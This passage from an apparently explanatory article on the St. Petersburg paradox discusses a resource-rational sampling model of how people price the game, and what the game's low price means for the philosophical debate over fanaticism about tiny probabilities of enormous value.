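In *A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of the St. Petersburg Paradox* (2019), Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues accept that the median heuristic fits the main experimental findings. They object that it is too specific to this game, because they wanted an explanation of risky choices in general. The heuristic also leaves out the tendency to overestimate the probability of extreme events, for which they cite a good deal of evidence.

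In their model, a person imagines a few possible outcomes of a gamble and judges its value from those. Large prizes come to mind more often than they occur. To correct for this, the model multiplies the utility of each imagined outcome by a weight w, which is the outcome's true probability divided by its probability of coming to mind. It then adds up the results and divides the total by the sum of the weights.

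Nobandegani and colleagues assume that people imagine only one outcome of the St. Petersburg game. The estimate is then w × u/w, which equals u, the utility of that outcome. The correction cancels out, so the estimated value of the game depends only on the prize people imagine. Applied directly to the standard prizes, their formula implies that people imagine $1 about 39 percent of the time, $2 about 24 percent and a larger prize about 37 percent. The true probabilities are 50, 25 and 25 percent.

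This could explain why Hayden and Platt's bids had peaks at $1 and $2 and a long tail of higher offers. If people bid the prize they imagine, their bids will differ even when they all use the same method. Some participants did something similar with a real coin. Thirteen comments described simulating the game, and one person flipped a coin a few times to settle on $2. The model also gives a price for the wheel version, which has no tosses to count.

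Nobandegani and colleagues simulated 1,000 bidders and report that the model reproduces four of Hayden and Platt's findings. Bids are usually below twice the opening prize, truncation has little effect on them, and they rise with repetition and with the opening prize. The matches on repetition and opening prize are less convincing than the other two. The simulated bids rise almost linearly from one game to ten, so each game adds about the same amount, whereas Hayden and Platt found that the price per game increased. As the opening prize goes from $1 to $10, the model's average bid stays between $1.50 and $4.50, although a player is certain to win at least $10 when the opening prize is $10. For that game, the median heuristic gives a price of $15 and Treisman's rule gives $20.

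## What the explanation implies for tiny chances of enormous value

The low price of the St. Petersburg game also matters to a debate in ethics about very unlikely but enormous benefits. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) introduces the problem with a choice called Dyson's Wager. A donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first would buy bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second would study how to build computers from positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. This research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives, simulated on such computers.

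Fanaticism is the view that any chance, however small, of a large enough finite good is better than a given sure good. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no upper limit on value must accept this view. A probability ε of an outcome with value V has an expected value of εV, which is more than a sure value v whenever V is greater than v/ε. If the research had one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of success, it would be better than saving one life for certain, if success would save more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives.

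Cramer's upper limit on value would avoid this, because a small enough chance of even the best outcome would then be worth less than v. Nicolaus Bernoulli's proposal to ignore very small chances would also avoid it.

### The low price as evidence

The game seems to be a clear case in which expected value gives the wrong answer, so opponents of fanaticism use it as evidence. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) replaces the dollars with happy lives, starting at 2. By the standard calculation, creating a coin that produces lives this way is better than saving any number of people from malaria, which Barrett finds implausible. The change matters because another dollar is less useful to a rich person, whereas the thousandth life saved is worth as much as the first.

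People can also use the game to help decide which probabilities are small enough to ignore. Barrett reports that the philosopher Bradley Monton suggests a threshold of one in two quadrillion. At that threshold, only about the first 50 tosses count (Barrett says 46), which would make the standard game worth about $25.

People bid about $2. To arrive at that bid by ignoring small chances, a person would have to ignore every prize with a probability below 1/16, which means counting only the first four tosses. Someone who applied the same threshold elsewhere would ignore a 5 percent chance of dying. The bids are therefore too low to support any threshold that philosophers would defend. Opponents of fanaticism need only the weaker judgment that the game is not worth a fortune.

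### If people price the game by its length

Treisman's proposal casts doubt on that judgment too. Suppose one person cares about every extra dollar equally, and another doesn't care about any dollar beyond the first million. If both price the game by its average length, both offer $2. Neither considered the rare prizes when bidding, so a low bid is equally likely whether or not the bidder cares about them, and it doesn't support either hypothesis over the other.

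Neither Wilkinson nor Barrett cites Treisman, and apparently no one else in the debate has used his proposal in this way. The argument extends his work to a question it was not meant to answer.

The argument doesn't depend on Treisman having found the right shortcut. The median prize also stays the same if the rare prizes grow or shrink. So does the chance of losing part of the fee, which Lopes thought people considered. The argument would be weaker if Neugebauer is right that people ignore chances below 1/32, because their bids would then reflect a real attitude to small probabilities, though not one worth recommending.

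Wilkinson argues more broadly against intuitions about small probabilities, citing experiments in other settings. In one, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In a third, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. Wilkinson concludes that people often treat small chances as zero, that this is clearly foolish, and that the intuition against fanaticism deserves little weight.

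These studies show that people make mistakes about chances of 1 percent. They are much weaker evidence about one chance in 10¹⁰⁰, which it can be sensible to ignore even if ignoring a 1 percent chance is foolish. People also err by giving small chances too much weight. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that many people happily buy lottery tickets, which offer a tiny chance of a large prize at a price above their expected value.

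In Wilkinson's examples, people know the probability but give it too little weight, whereas on Treisman's account they never weigh the probabilities of the rare prizes at all. The second mistake would undermine the bids more, but only for the St. Petersburg game.

### How far the argument goes

If people reach a low price for the game by a bad method, their price is no evidence of what the game is worth, but it may still be correct. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence of a room's temperature, but the room may still be at 20 degrees. To show that the price is too low, a defender of fanaticism would need a separate reason to think that the game is worth more.

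Some people, including Cramer and Nicolaus Bernoulli, reject a high price even after doing the full calculation. Barrett says anti-fanatical convictions grow stronger with reflection. A shortcut that people use because they can't see how to add up the prizes does not explain why some still refuse after adding them up. Their first low price may still influence them, though, and philosophers who have studied the paradox for years are an unusual group. An experiment could ask people for a price before and after they see the sum, to test whether their answer changes.

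Barrett has another objection to fanaticism, which doesn't depend on how much people would pay to play the game. Every possible result of the game is finite, but fanaticism implies that the game is better than any finite result. The player is then certain to be disappointed, which is odd.

The most serious limit is that Treisman's shortcut cannot explain why people reject the research in Dyson's Wager. The donor has no tosses to count, so the shortcut cannot be used to value the research. The median heuristic does apply. The median result is no lives saved for the research and one for the bednets, so a person who compared medians would choose the bednets. But that person would also choose the bednets over a 49 percent chance of saving a million people, which hardly anyone would do. People who reject Dyson's Wager are probably responding to how small the chance is.

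Treisman's account therefore weakens one piece of evidence against fanaticism, but it does little to weaken the intuition about Dyson's Wager. It is also not an argument for fanaticism.

### The costs of each view

Wilkinson offers such support. Saving 10 billion people with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one person for certain. Saving a vastly larger number with a probability of 0.999999² seems better still. Each further step multiplies the probability by 0.999999 and enormously increases the number of people who could be saved. After about 230 million steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in 10¹⁰⁰. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving one person for certain.

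To resist this, an opponent must hold that at some step no increase in the number of lives can make up for the slightly lower probability. Barrett accepts this and says the boundary is vague, which explains why nobody can identify the step. Similarly, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. It is still strange that such a small loss of probability could outweigh any gain, but Barrett thinks fanaticism is stranger.

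Wilkinson's other main argument concerns lives that the choice does not affect. Barrett illustrates it with a simplified example in which each of the table's five columns has a 20 percent chance. That is far too large to raise the usual worry about fanaticism, but it keeps the table small.

| Lives in each case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
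| Lives elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe option plus lives elsewhere | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Long shot plus lives elsewhere | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With the lives elsewhere included, the two options are equally likely to produce each total from 1 to 4. In the remaining case, the safe option's total is 5 and the long shot's is 1,000, so the long shot is better overall. This follows from stochastic dominance, the principle that a gamble is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Someone who preferred the safe option on its own must now switch, although the choice doesn't affect the lives elsewhere.

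Wilkinson shows that the same can happen with truly tiny chances, given enough uncertainty about the rest of the world. A donor's choice could then depend on their uncertainty about how well life went in ancient Egypt. Worse, the donor might have to choose the long shot today even though they know that after years of research into an ancient civilization they would choose the safe option, whatever they found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

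One reply uses the St. Petersburg game. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) considers separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected lives to two options never changes which is better. Suppose game W pays 2, 4, 8 and so on in lives, and an extra coin toss decides how two other games, X and Y, pay. On heads, X pays 1 life and Y pays twice the result of W, minus 1. On tails, X and Y swap. Taken separately, X and Y each have a one-half chance of 1 life, a quarter chance of 3, an eighth chance of 7 and so on, so each is worse than W. By separability, X and Y together should then be worse than two copies of W, but they always add up to twice W.

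Separability and stochastic dominance therefore conflict even for people who accept fanaticism, as long as value has no upper limit. Fanatics can still apply separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Barrett objects that this restriction abandons the original reason for the principle, that distant lives should not affect the choice at all. Wilkinson maintains in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the argument about ancient Egypt survives these objections.

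Barrett also argues that a fanatic can be led into guaranteed losses. A fanatic offered a choice between a St. Petersburg game and a slightly better one played with a different coin will pay a little for the better game. Once the better game has been played, its result is finite, so the fanatic will pay any finite amount to exchange that result for the original game. Barrett admits that people who ignore small probabilities can also be led into losses, though not unlimited ones. Another drawback of Barrett's preferred theory, which ignores tiny chances of making an enormous difference, is that it sometimes violates stochastic dominance.

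Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has a strange implication: it must give up any sure good for a tiny chance of enormous gain, sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Choosing among these depends on how much weight each intuition deserves, so it matters whether the low price people would pay for the game is good evidence. But that price is only one consideration among several, and Barrett's case can hold without it.

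Recent work has not settled the matter. *Evaluating the Infinite* gives infinite values different sizes, and on its theory any real chance of an ordinary infinite payoff is worth more than the St. Petersburg game. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argued that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should act as fanaticism recommends. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a middle position. He argues that rational people may differ in how they treat extreme risks, but may not adopt either fanaticism or its rejection in its most comprehensive form. He adds that in practice even people who reject fanaticism must very often rank their options by expected value.

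### The shortcut as a decision rule

The expectation heuristic doesn't offer another general way to avoid fanaticism, even though it gives the St. Petersburg game a modest price. Many choices involve nothing like a number of tosses, so the heuristic can't be applied to them. Even among coin games, it gives the same price whether the top prize is $4 or $1,000,000.

It also leads to fanaticism itself in some games. Suppose a game ends on the first toss 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise lasts exactly 20,001 tosses, with the prize doubling on each toss as usual. The average length is

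0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 20,001 = 21

and the prize on toss 21 is $1,048,576. A person who followed the heuristic would pay more than a million dollars for a game that almost always returns $1.

If a game lasts N tosses with probability q and one toss otherwise, its average length is 1 + q(N − 1), so the heuristic's price is 2 raised to the power q(N − 1). However small q is, a large enough N makes this price higher than any given sure sum.
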